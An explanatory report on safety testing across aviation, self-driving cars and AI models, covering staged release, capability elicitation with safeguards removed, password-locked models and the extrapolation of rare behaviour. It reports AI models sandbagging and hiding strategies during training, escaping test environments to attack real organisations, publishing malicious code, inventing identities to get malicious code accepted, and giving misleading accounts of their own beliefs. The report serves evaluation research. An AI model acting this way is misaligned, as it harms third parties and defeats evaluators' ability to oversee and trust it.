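| August 18, 2023 | DMV asks Cruise to halve its fleet | Recent crashes, including one with a fire engine |
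| October 24, 2023 | DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | A pedestrian's injury and Cruise's account of it |

The August 10 decision added daytime traffic and the rest of the city at the same time as the 5 mph increase, so it was less cautious than the speed change alone suggests.

Cruise reported that in its first million driverless miles, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in a comparable setting. This was useful evidence about ordinary collisions, although the cars drove many of those miles at night. It provided very little evidence about the worst collisions. After a million miles without a death, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 deaths per million miles, about 275 times the American rate for human drivers.

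By August, the city's fire department had also recorded 55 cases that year in which driverless cars, including Waymo's, got in the way of its crews. These cases rarely counted as collisions, but they suggested that the cars handled unusual scenes badly. The commission approved the expansion over the city's objections.

On October 2, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the safe response when something goes wrong, but in this case it injured her further.

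The crash happened at about 9:30 p.m., shortly before the hours of the 2022 permit would have begun. The wider permit was not to blame, since the same sequence could have occurred at 11 p.m. at 30 mph. Smaller steps in speed or hours would probably not have revealed the fault either. The hazard was a person trapped under the car after a collision, and neither the collision rate nor the speed cap indicated it. Waymo's good crash record likewise did not cover freeway closures, which its cars later had trouble with.

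The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology, and said the company had first shown it video that ended before the dragging. A flight-test director sees the measurements as they arrive, but a regulator who depends on the company for them can approve the next step on incomplete evidence. The DMV was able to reverse the expansion by stopping the whole fleet with one order, but it did so only after someone had been seriously hurt.

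### Staged release of AI models

AI developers sometimes widen access in a similar way. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). Before the last release, researchers asked people to rate how credible the models' writing was, and the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse. The steps were fairly small and the ratings changed smoothly, which was a good reason to continue. But anyone could download the models, so OpenAI could not have taken them back.

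A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Withdrawal stops further use, but users keep any attack software or dangerous instructions they have already saved.

Small steps are harder to define for access than for airspeed. If 1 user in 100,000 wants to do serious harm, a trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users has only a 1% chance of including such a person, while a release to 10 million would include about 100. Vetting the users makes the trial even less representative. A year without misuse among trusted hospitals and security firms is therefore weak evidence about a public release, just as smooth flight at low speed is weak evidence about flutter at higher speeds.

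A good warning sign is also hard to find. Engineers can see a wing's damping within seconds, but a developer may learn of a successful cyberattack months later or never, because attackers try to hide. The rate of completed attacks, which people care about most, can also stay near zero and then rise sharply. If an attack takes 20 independent steps and a model succeeds at each with 80% probability, it completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 95%, 36%. Success per step gives earlier warning, for the same reason that F is often more useful than damping, but a developer tracking it would still miss a model that found a three-step shortcut.

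Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out a procedure for training new models that was close to the one used in flight testing. It called for tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better algorithms. The tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level. If they worked as intended, a model that passed would still be at least a factor of 1.5 below that level at the next test, after another fourfold increase.

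But capability can also rise between tests for other reasons. Davidson and colleagues found that some improvements in tools and prompting were worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, well beyond a sixfold allowance. Users can make such improvements after release, when the developer no longer controls the steps.

Staged release is still much better than giving everyone access at once, particularly for a hosted model that its developer monitors for misuse and can withdraw. Developers could learn more from each stage by changing fewer things at a time. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 combined a stronger model with classifiers that intervened less often. If misuse rose after a release like that, it would be hard to tell whether the model or the classifiers had caused the rise. Flight testers often hold the Mach number or the altitude fixed while they raise the speed, which makes a change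 in damping much easier to explain.

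## Testing AI models with their restrictions removed

Before giving more people access to a model, a developer needs to know what they could do with it if the safeguards failed. Tests with all the safeguards on can't show this, because the safeguards block or reroute the requests that matter most. Developers therefore also test the model with some safeguards off and compare the results with the level of capability they consider dangerous.

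Developers can remove a model's restrictions to different degrees. They can disable the classifiers around a model but keep its training to decline harmful requests, or they can make a helpful-only version, which they train not to refuse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of the first kind. A model with only its classifiers disabled may still decline a task, so a low score can reflect refusals as well as a lack of skill.

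### From a score to an upper bound

A test score shows only that a model can do at least that well, but a safety decision requires an upper limit on how well it will do in use. The model could exceed its score if attackers are better than the testers at getting performance out of it, or if it did worse in the test than it would in use.

To deal with skilled attackers, developers hire a red team, people who play the attackers. The red team's best result is a reasonable bound on what real attackers could achieve if the team has at least as much skill, time and computing power as they do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tries to match its tests to particular attackers. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that attackers differ in technical ability, knowledge of the subject and computing resources. A red team of fifty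 paid specialists probably outmatches a lone criminal but may not outmatch a government.

The bound also becomes outdated as methods improve. A developer that hosts its model can repeat the tests when better methods appear. If it releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, its red team would have to match every method outside researchers later invent for the bound to hold.

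The second problem, a model that does worse in the test than in use, is harder. Evaluators have two main ways to deal with it.

### Prompting a model that doesn't refuse

The cheaper method is to give a helpful-only model good instructions and tools and record its best results. Developers like it because the same version serves for many dangerous tasks. To treat the result as an upper bound, they need to believe three things:

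- They have listed every plausible reason for the model to underperform.
- The training that stopped the refusals also removed most of those causes.
- Any cause that remains is unlikely.

Reluctance to do harm should be fairly easy to rule out with training that includes a few dangerous tasks, because the reluctance affects many kinds of request. Imitation is harder to rule out. A model that learned from human writing may tackle a problem as a person would, even if it has a better, less human method.

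The most difficult cause is sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose, for example to look less dangerous. If a model sandbags on only a few important tasks, the behavior might never come up during helpful-only training.

Evaluators can look for signs of sandbagging by checking whether a model can think of the strategy, whether its score drops below the trend set by smaller models, and whether it fails easy questions while solving hard ones. The last two checks work well in mathematics, where people know roughly what to expect, but badly for a skill such as fooling a monitoring system, because nobody knows what a normal score looks like. The first check was reassuring when models could barely reason about being tested, but by 2026 they did so at length.

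### Training the model on the task

In the other method, evaluators train the model further on some of the dangerous tasks and test it on the rest. If the model was holding back, training that rewards success should stop it from doing so, but only under certain conditions.

For training to reveal what the model can do, the model has to hold back on the training tasks too. Suppose it sandbags on one task out of 20, and the evaluators pick 10 at random for training. Half the time, the training set will not contain that task. In those cases, the model will look fully cooperative throughout training and then fail the task it was sandbagging on.

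The training also has to reward better performance than people can show or recognize. If experts write example answers, the model may learn only to match the experts. In METR's RE-Bench tests, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to copy the experts might have made them worse. Grading the model's own answers avoids this problem, but only if the graders can tell a good answer from a mediocre one.

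Finally, the training has to work. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, can strengthen only the strategies the model tries. If the model uses its best strategy once in 1,000 attempts, a run of 5,000 attempts will almost certainly include it. If it uses that strategy once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.5%. A model could therefore hide its best strategy by deliberately avoiding it. People can counter this by suggesting strategies and checking that the model follows them, provided they can guess which strategies are good.

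Training can also make a test overstate the model's latent capability, by teaching the model something it could not do before. This hardly matters for an open-weight model, because an attacker could do the same training, but it matters more for a hosted model whose users can only send it prompts.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Evaluators normally can't tell how well an elicitation method works, because they don't know how much ability there is to find. Researchers have solved this problem by building models with an ability that they hid themselves. They train a model to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't, and then try to recover the ability without the password. The result is easy to express as a share:

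share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 60% with the password, 10% without it and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless given a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability in full. It also tended to recover other locked abilities, even those with different passwords. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked, but it was less dependable.

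The locks in that study may have been too easy to open. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, ICML 2025) added a tougher one, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. The paper compared further training with prompting and with steering (adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs). On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of locked model, and steering did not. On a programming task, only further training recovered it from the model with the tougher lock. The paper therefore recommends further training wherever evaluators can do it, with prompting as the next best choice on multiple-choice tests. Combining methods also tended to help.

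### Why a lock differs from a natural gap

These experiments are good evidence that a method which fails on locked models is too weak to rely on, but weaker evidence that a method which succeeds will find every capability in an ordinary model.

Researchers create a lock by briefly training a finished model to hide an ability. The ability stays intact, and a small change can restore it. A gap that arises naturally may not close with a similar change. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC Prize's games largely because the software discarded its reasoning, and searching for a hidden refusal would not have revealed this. In other cases, a model may have parts of a skill but have never combined them.

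Hofstätter and colleagues' results show how much the type of lock matters. Prompting looked adequate with one lock and task, but not after they changed both. A model that learned to hide an ability during its original training might differ from both kinds of locked model more than those two kinds differ from each other.

In such experiments, researchers can also hide only an ability that they have already seen, because they need the score with the password for comparison. They therefore can't test the case that worries evaluators most, which is a skill that nobody has yet managed to bring out.

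The best reply to these objections is to test methods on many different locks. If one method opened all of them, including some its inventors had not seen, that would be a good reason to expect it to work on a new kind. But further training, which did best in these two studies, is the method outside evaluators can use least often.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Developers of open-weight models have the strongest reason to test them without safeguards, since they can't stop users from removing the safeguards. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It published the results as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

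Even these versions did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI cited these findings as part of its reason for releasing the models.

The study used a stated baseline and a strong red team. OpenAI's researchers knew the model better than any attacker would, and few criminals could have afforded the same training, so the result is a plausible upper bound on what most attackers could have done in 2025. It is less convincing for later years, because the weights remain available while training methods and agent software keep improving. The comparison with other open-weight models can also justify a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, without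 anyone assessing the total increase in danger.

### A gap that grows with size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much dangerous capability safeguards were holding back in ten open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The smallest had 0.5 billion parameters and the largest 405 billion. They estimated each model's "effective dangerous capability" as

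accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that the model gets right, and compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that it agrees to answer. Accuracy is multiplied by compliance to give a single score, and the safety gap is the difference between the model's scores with and without safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened as models got larger.

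This can happen even if the safeguards work equally well at every size. Suppose, for example, that they reduce compliance from 90% to 10%.

| | Accuracy | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 4% | 36% | 32 points |
| Large model | 75% | 7.5% | 67.5% | 60 points |

The two models are 31.5 points apart without safeguards but only 3.5 points apart with them, because the safeguards hide most of the larger model's additional knowledge. An evaluator who tested only the released versions might therefore think the models about equally safe.

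The measure overstates the gap for models that know little. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would still get about 25% right by guessing. With the compliance rates in the example, it would have a gap of 20 points, all from guesses. Subtracting the guesses would make the gap grow faster with model size in relative terms, so guessing doesn't account for the finding.

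A more serious limitation is that answering multiple-choice questions is very different from carrying out an attack. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model is as accurate on the requests it agrees to answer as on the mostly harmless questions. The finding is good evidence of the trend's direction, but the gap in points is a poor measure of how much real danger the safeguards prevent.

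The toolkit handles refusals better than some tests do. It takes whichever of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability, even when the model would otherwise have refused. This keeps refusals from being counted as ignorance, the way empty replies are in the FUSE knowledge test.

Dombrowski and colleagues also looked at what developers had published about their own tests. As far as they could tell, Meta and Alibaba had evaluated Llama and Qwen only with safeguards in place, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations.

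### When tests reached real systems

A safeguard that lowers a model's score in a hacking test would also stop the model from attacking a real target, so testers who switch it off depend on the test environment to contain the model. That containment failed several times in the summer of 2026.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The models had been looking for a piece of secret data in a fictional network built by an outside company, Irregular. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 published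 harmful code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it before the library removed it about an hour later.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of revealing the problem, so it is not surprising that ordinary spot checks missed it. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had skipped. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

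AISI's incident was different because AISI had deliberately given its models internet access, to match what a human attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, a model took actions against real people or organizations. In the worst case, a model invented online identities to persuade the volunteers who ran a public software project to accept malicious code. A volunteer noticed and refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on July 28, stopped the tests within about an hour, and found no evidence of lasting harm.

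Mythos 5 made nine of the 10 runs, which was 21% of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made the other, out of 35 runs. These rates are far higher than Anthropic's 1 in 23,500, but the conditions were very different. AISI's models all had an open connection, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the models would behave like this in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to break into anything and the safeguards are on.

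### Misjudged motives

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had changed its view. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added hints that the internet was real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that the company had relied too heavily on the model's statements about its own beliefs.

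AISI's investigators reached a similar conclusion from their own replications. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

Evaluators who look for sandbagging in capability tests often read a model's reasoning to see whether it was trying. If that reasoning can be a poor guide to why a model attacked, evaluators who rely on it can also misjudge why a model failed a test.

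### What the testers changed

Anthropic and AISI both paused their riskiest cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions it now applies to outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluators verify this before each evaluation.
- They first have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision.
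- They confirm that the task has a permitted solution, since models that face an impossible task tend to look for forbidden ones.
- The prompt tells the model what it must not do. "You do not have internet access" is a claim that may be false, whereas "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection is open.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes out of bounds.

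AISI made comparable changes to network access, monitoring and test design. It was ready to resume most of its tests by October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard at AISI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests it has run in which another AI model simulates everything outside the tested model, so that no action can reach a real system.

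These precautions are also restrictions, and they can hide capability. AISI had opened the internet connection because real attackers can download whatever tools they need. A model in a sealed environment may fail because it lacks a tool that an attacker could easily download. A monitor that ends runs also leaves gaps in the results, as a guardrail does when it blocks tasks.

That loss is justified after the summer's incidents, and evaluators can recover part of it. They can install common tools in the sealed environment in advance, or allow connections only to an approved list of sites. They should also report how many runs the monitor ended.

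### Safety allowances for weak elicitation

Because elicitation may not reveal a model's full capability, a developer can act before the measured score reaches the danger level. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can solve 60% of a set of attack tasks. The right safety allowance is hard to choose, but with one of 15 points, the company would tighten its safeguards at a measured score of 45%.

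After allowing for the growth in effective compute it permitted between tests, Anthropic's 2023 policy left a margin of only 1.5 times for capabilities that evaluators failed to elicit. Evaluators already use many of the known elicitation methods, so only the gains they miss count against this margin, but missing even a twofold gain would have exceeded it. The policy's arithmetic supported the testing schedule much better than it supported the margin.

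Later frameworks moved away from a single factor. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy called for informal forecasts of how much results would rise with further training and elicitation before the next full round of tests. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework use alert thresholds, meant to warn the company if a model might reach a critical level before the next evaluation. OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for narrowing the elicitation gap itself by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best agent software available. In each case the size of the allowance depends largely on the company's judgement.

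The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, commits companies that sign its safety chapter to including a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for improvements after the test, weak elicitation and safeguards that people get around. The code sets no number and leaves each company to justify its own. That makes sense for risks that have no common unit, but two companies could choose very different margins for the same model.

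The code mentions one promising basis for a number, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. For each model it releases, a company could record how far the best result anyone later obtained exceeded its own. Suppose it has nine such gaps and the largest is 18 points. If the next gap follows the same pattern, there is a 1 in 10 chance that it will be the largest of the ten, so an allowance of 18 points would be too small about 10% of the time. Reducing this to 1% by the same method would take 99 past gaps, and no company has had nearly that many major releases.

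Past gaps may also be a poor guide to future ones. Two software settings added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC Prize's games, which would have exceeded an allowance of 18 points. And the record would include only the gaps that somebody discovered, so an allowance based on it would tend to be too small.

### What outside evaluators need

To estimate a model's own capability, an outside evaluator needs:

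- a version without classifiers, and a helpful-only version if the developer has one
- permission to train the model further, or developer staff who will do the training on request
- the model's reasoning, and a log of every safeguard that intervened
- enough time and computing power to investigate failures and repeat runs
- the developer's own best results and settings, to show whether the evaluator's elicitation is weaker

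The EU code similarly asks companies to give evaluation teams suitable access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

After the incidents, evaluators also need secure test environments and live monitoring. Large institutes can afford these, but small university groups may not be able to, so fewer groups may run the most informative tests.

Access depends heavily on the developer's goodwill. AISI was able to switch off the classifiers on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because the companies trusted it. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

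The terms of access determine which errors an outside reviewer can catch. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR. They worked only from the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether the company's argument follows from its evidence, but they can't rerun a test to see whether a low score came from a weak model or weak elicitation.

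METR has broader access for its investigation of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. Under an initial eight-week agreement, it can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the set that its own search had missed.

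## Simulation and extrapolation beyond the tested range

When testing a system beyond its operating limit is too dangerous or too expensive, engineers can simulate the untested case, or fit a curve to the cases they have and extend it. Evaluators can switch off an AI model's classifiers for a test, but nobody will let a car keep driving toward a pedestrian to find out whether it would have stopped.

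### Replaying a safety driver's takeover

A safety driver who takes over from a self-driving car may prevent a crash, but then nobody sees what the car would have done. Counterfactual simulation estimates what would have happened by replaying the scene without the takeover.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied this method to Waymo's cars around Phoenix. The cars drove 6.1 million miles with a safety driver in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. The replay of a takeover had up to four steps:

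1. The simulator starts from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data just before the takeover, and runs the software version that the car was using at the time.
2. It checks whether the car's simulated path ever overlaps with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If the paths overlap, it replaces the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would react, since a real driver might have braked or swerved.
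4. If the two still collide, analysts estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The model in step 3 responds to each situation in one fixed way, with a human reaction time and human limits on braking and steering. Waymo calibrated it on real collisions and near misses. A real driver might react faster or be distracted by a phone, so Schwall and colleagues call the results informative but not definitive.

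More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The few that did changed the record a great deal:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Between crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In the actual record, 78% of contacts were rear-end collisions, and in every one another vehicle ran into the Waymo. With the replays included, the share drops to 34%. A safety driver can do little about a car coming from behind but can often brake for one that pulls out in front, so the actual record left out most of the crossing collisions. It also left out five of the eight most severe contacts, which were hard enough to set off an airbag.

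The replays probably miss some contacts too. The reaction model runs only when paths overlap, so it can remove a simulated contact but never add one. If another driver slowed because the safety driver swerved, the replay may keep the slowing even though it removes the swerve.

Assumptions can also determine how severe a simulated crash is. In one replay, a car came the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 mph because the analysts assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to react.

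Even so, these replays are among the more trustworthy uses of simulation, because each starts from a real event and covers only a few seconds, in conditions where the car was already driving. Since they stay within those conditions, they provide little evidence about conditions outside the operating envelope, which here excluded heavy rain, dust storms and roads with limits above 45 mph. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company checks its simulator's assumptions on closed courses and does not consider simulation alone enough to decide that a car is ready.

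### Putting the car into fatal crashes

Schwall and colleagues found no severe crashes, actual or simulated, but 6.1 million miles is too few to estimate their rate precisely. By the rule of three, the upper bound on that rate is about one every 2 million miles.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started instead from 107 fatal crashes that occurred between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, which lies partly within Waymo's service area. An outside engineering firm that did not know the study's purpose reconstructed how the vehicles had moved. The researchers were left with 72 crashes after they excluded those with poor records, unmapped roads or speed limits above 45 mph, and chose not to replace the drivers of motorcycles or heavy vehicles in simulation.

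They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. The software played either the initiator, who made the first unexpected move, or the responder, who had to react to it.

Scanlon and colleagues adjusted the timing of the simulations so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. If they had instead started the Waymo where a speeding human driver had started, it would have arrived later and missed the crash by luck. They also assumed that the other road user would take no evasive action, ran each simulation five times, and kept the worst result.

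| Waymo's role | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In the four less severe ones, a vehicle turned left across the Waymo's path, and the Waymo was going 19% to 66% slower at impact than the human driver had been. In one case, the impact speed dropped from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%.

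The responder results are more informative. As the initiator, the software avoided the crash by stopping at red lights, staying in its lane and waiting for a gap. This is useful but unsurprising, since most human drivers would also have stopped at those red lights. The sample contains only cases in which a human crashed, so the score of 52 out of 52 does not measure Waymo's margin over the average driver. Scanlon and colleagues suggest comparing the software with an attentive human as further work.

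The sample of human crashes also can't include crashes that only an automated car would cause. No reconstruction of those crashes would have shown that a Cruise car might drag a pedestrian while trying to pull over. Scanlon and colleagues therefore warn against treating their results as a comprehensive estimate of safety.

### Learned simulators

Developers increasingly use neural networks to generate what a car's cameras and lidar (laser distance sensors) would detect. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Engineers can send the car down a different route than it took in a recorded drive, add other road users, or change the weather with a text prompt. The simulator has produced snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado and an elephant, and Waymo says it can create situations its fleet has never encountered.

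This could help fill gaps such as the lack of snow in Waymo's crash record. But a model that learned what snow looks like from videos may still incorrectly simulate how falling snow scatters a lidar beam or how well tyres grip. Waymo's announcement has no figures on how closely simulated drives match real ones. EVMagz reports that the self-driving company Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on a project funded by the British government to find out whether such simulators are good enough for formal safety evaluation.

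One way to check a simulator is to compare overall statistics, such as how often the car brakes hard. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, argues that this is not enough. The rates might match even though the car brakes for imaginary pedestrians in the simulator and for shredded tyres on the real road. Urtasun's company, Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, instead recreates real drives and compares the simulated truck's path with the real one:

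realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports that Waabi's simulator scored 99.7% in comparisons of clips about 20 seconds long. Urtasun describes the score as an error of 10 cm over 30 m of driving. Jamie Shotton, Wayve's chief scientist, called it a strong result but said its significance was unclear without technical details.

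An average like this is good evidence about common situations but weak evidence about rare ones. If 999 clips had an error of 0.3% and one had an error of 50%, the score would still round to 99.7%. Waabi also can't calculate a score for a situation its trucks have never been in.

Simulated traffic has to be realistic as well. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a widely used benchmark described in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), scores how closely simulated road users match recorded human driving in speed, spacing and position on the road. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate than agents that scored 0.725. A simulator that used the higher-scoring model might therefore have more lifelike traffic but too many crashes.

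Errors in a simulator can make a car look too good or too bad. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Most of the studies therefore can't be used to determine whether a more realistic picture makes safety test results more accurate.

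An imperfect simulator can still be useful if engineers correct its results with real data. Suppose a car braked hard in 3% of 10,000 simulated scenes. In 500 scenes that it also drove in reality, it braked hard 4% of the time in simulation and 5% on the road. The simulated rate was one point too low, so adding a point to the 3% gives a corrected estimate of 4% for all the scenes.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a refined version of this correction. With plenty of simulated scenes, the number of real tests needed for a given precision falls to 1 − ρ² of the original, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. A correlation of 0.8 cuts it to 36%, but one of 0.3 only to 91%. A poor simulator saves little work, but it doesn't distort the answer, because the real tests correct it. Outside the operating envelope, there are no real tests to do this. *Sim2Val*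 applies the method to averages and leaves rare extremes to other methods.

### Where a flight simulator's data run out

Flight simulators have the same problem, and their engineers deal with it by stating where the data come from. They divide the conditions that a simulator can reproduce into three regions:

- In the flight-test region, engineers have compared the simulator with measurements from the real aircraft.
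- In the wind-tunnel or analytical region, they rely on scale models and calculations. These are useful, but air may separate from a small model's wing differently than from a full-size one.
- In the extrapolated region, they have only extended the trends from the other two.

Extrapolation can fail badly when a wing stalls. Suppose a wing's lift coefficient, a measure of lift that doesn't depend on speed, rises by 0.1 for each degree of angle of attack, and test flights stop at 12°, where it is 1.2. A straight line fits all the flight data and predicts 2.0 at 20°. But if the wing stalls at 15°, the real coefficient at 20° might be 1.1. A pilot trained in a simulator that uses the straight line would learn that pulling back harder produces more lift, when in the real aircraft it would deepen the stall.

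For years, airline pilots mostly practised the approach to a stall, and their simulators did not have to be accurate much beyond the stall warning. After Congress and the FAA required training in full stalls, the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2014) proposed requirements for simulating full stalls, upsets and icing. The FAA issued the final rule in March 2016. A simulator used for full-stall training must model the aircraft to at least 10° beyond the stall angle, including the shaking, weaker controls and tendency to roll.

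Engineers validate the model against flight-test data where available. Data are scarce further into the stall because the tests are dangerous, so the FAA accepts a "type representative" model, which reproduces how that type of aircraft typically behaves without matching every measurement. An expert pilot who knows how the aircraft stalls then evaluates the simulator.

One pilot's judgement is a weak check on a model's exact numbers, but it is reasonable for stall training. Pilots need to learn to recognize a stall and lower the nose promptly, and they can learn this from a model that doesn't predict the exact roll rate. Such a model would be much less suitable for working out what happens deep in a stall. For a wing that stalls at an angle of attack of 15°, the rule requires a model up to 25°, while Air France 447 passed 40°.

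### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

An AI model may answer 1,000 test queries safely and still produce something dangerous once people send it billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from the small test:

1. Draw a sample of queries, for example 1,000, of the same kind that the model will receive in use.
2. For each query, estimate the probability p of a harmful answer. One way is to collect many answers to the same query. A cheaper way is to calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.
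3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and convert each p to a score, −log(−log p). Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The line comes from extreme-value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the line in step 3 nearly straight.

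Extrapolation extends a trend seen in testing to larger numbers of queries. If the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance, extrapolation uses that increase to estimate the chance for the worst of 10,000.

| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000 |
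| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 18 |

Extrapolation magnifies small measurement errors. If the measured chance for 1,000 queries were 1 in 500, the forecast for 100,000 would be 1 in 17 instead of 1 in 49. Fitting ten points instead of two helps, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which queries are in the sample.

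A test of the method used 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both statistics cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

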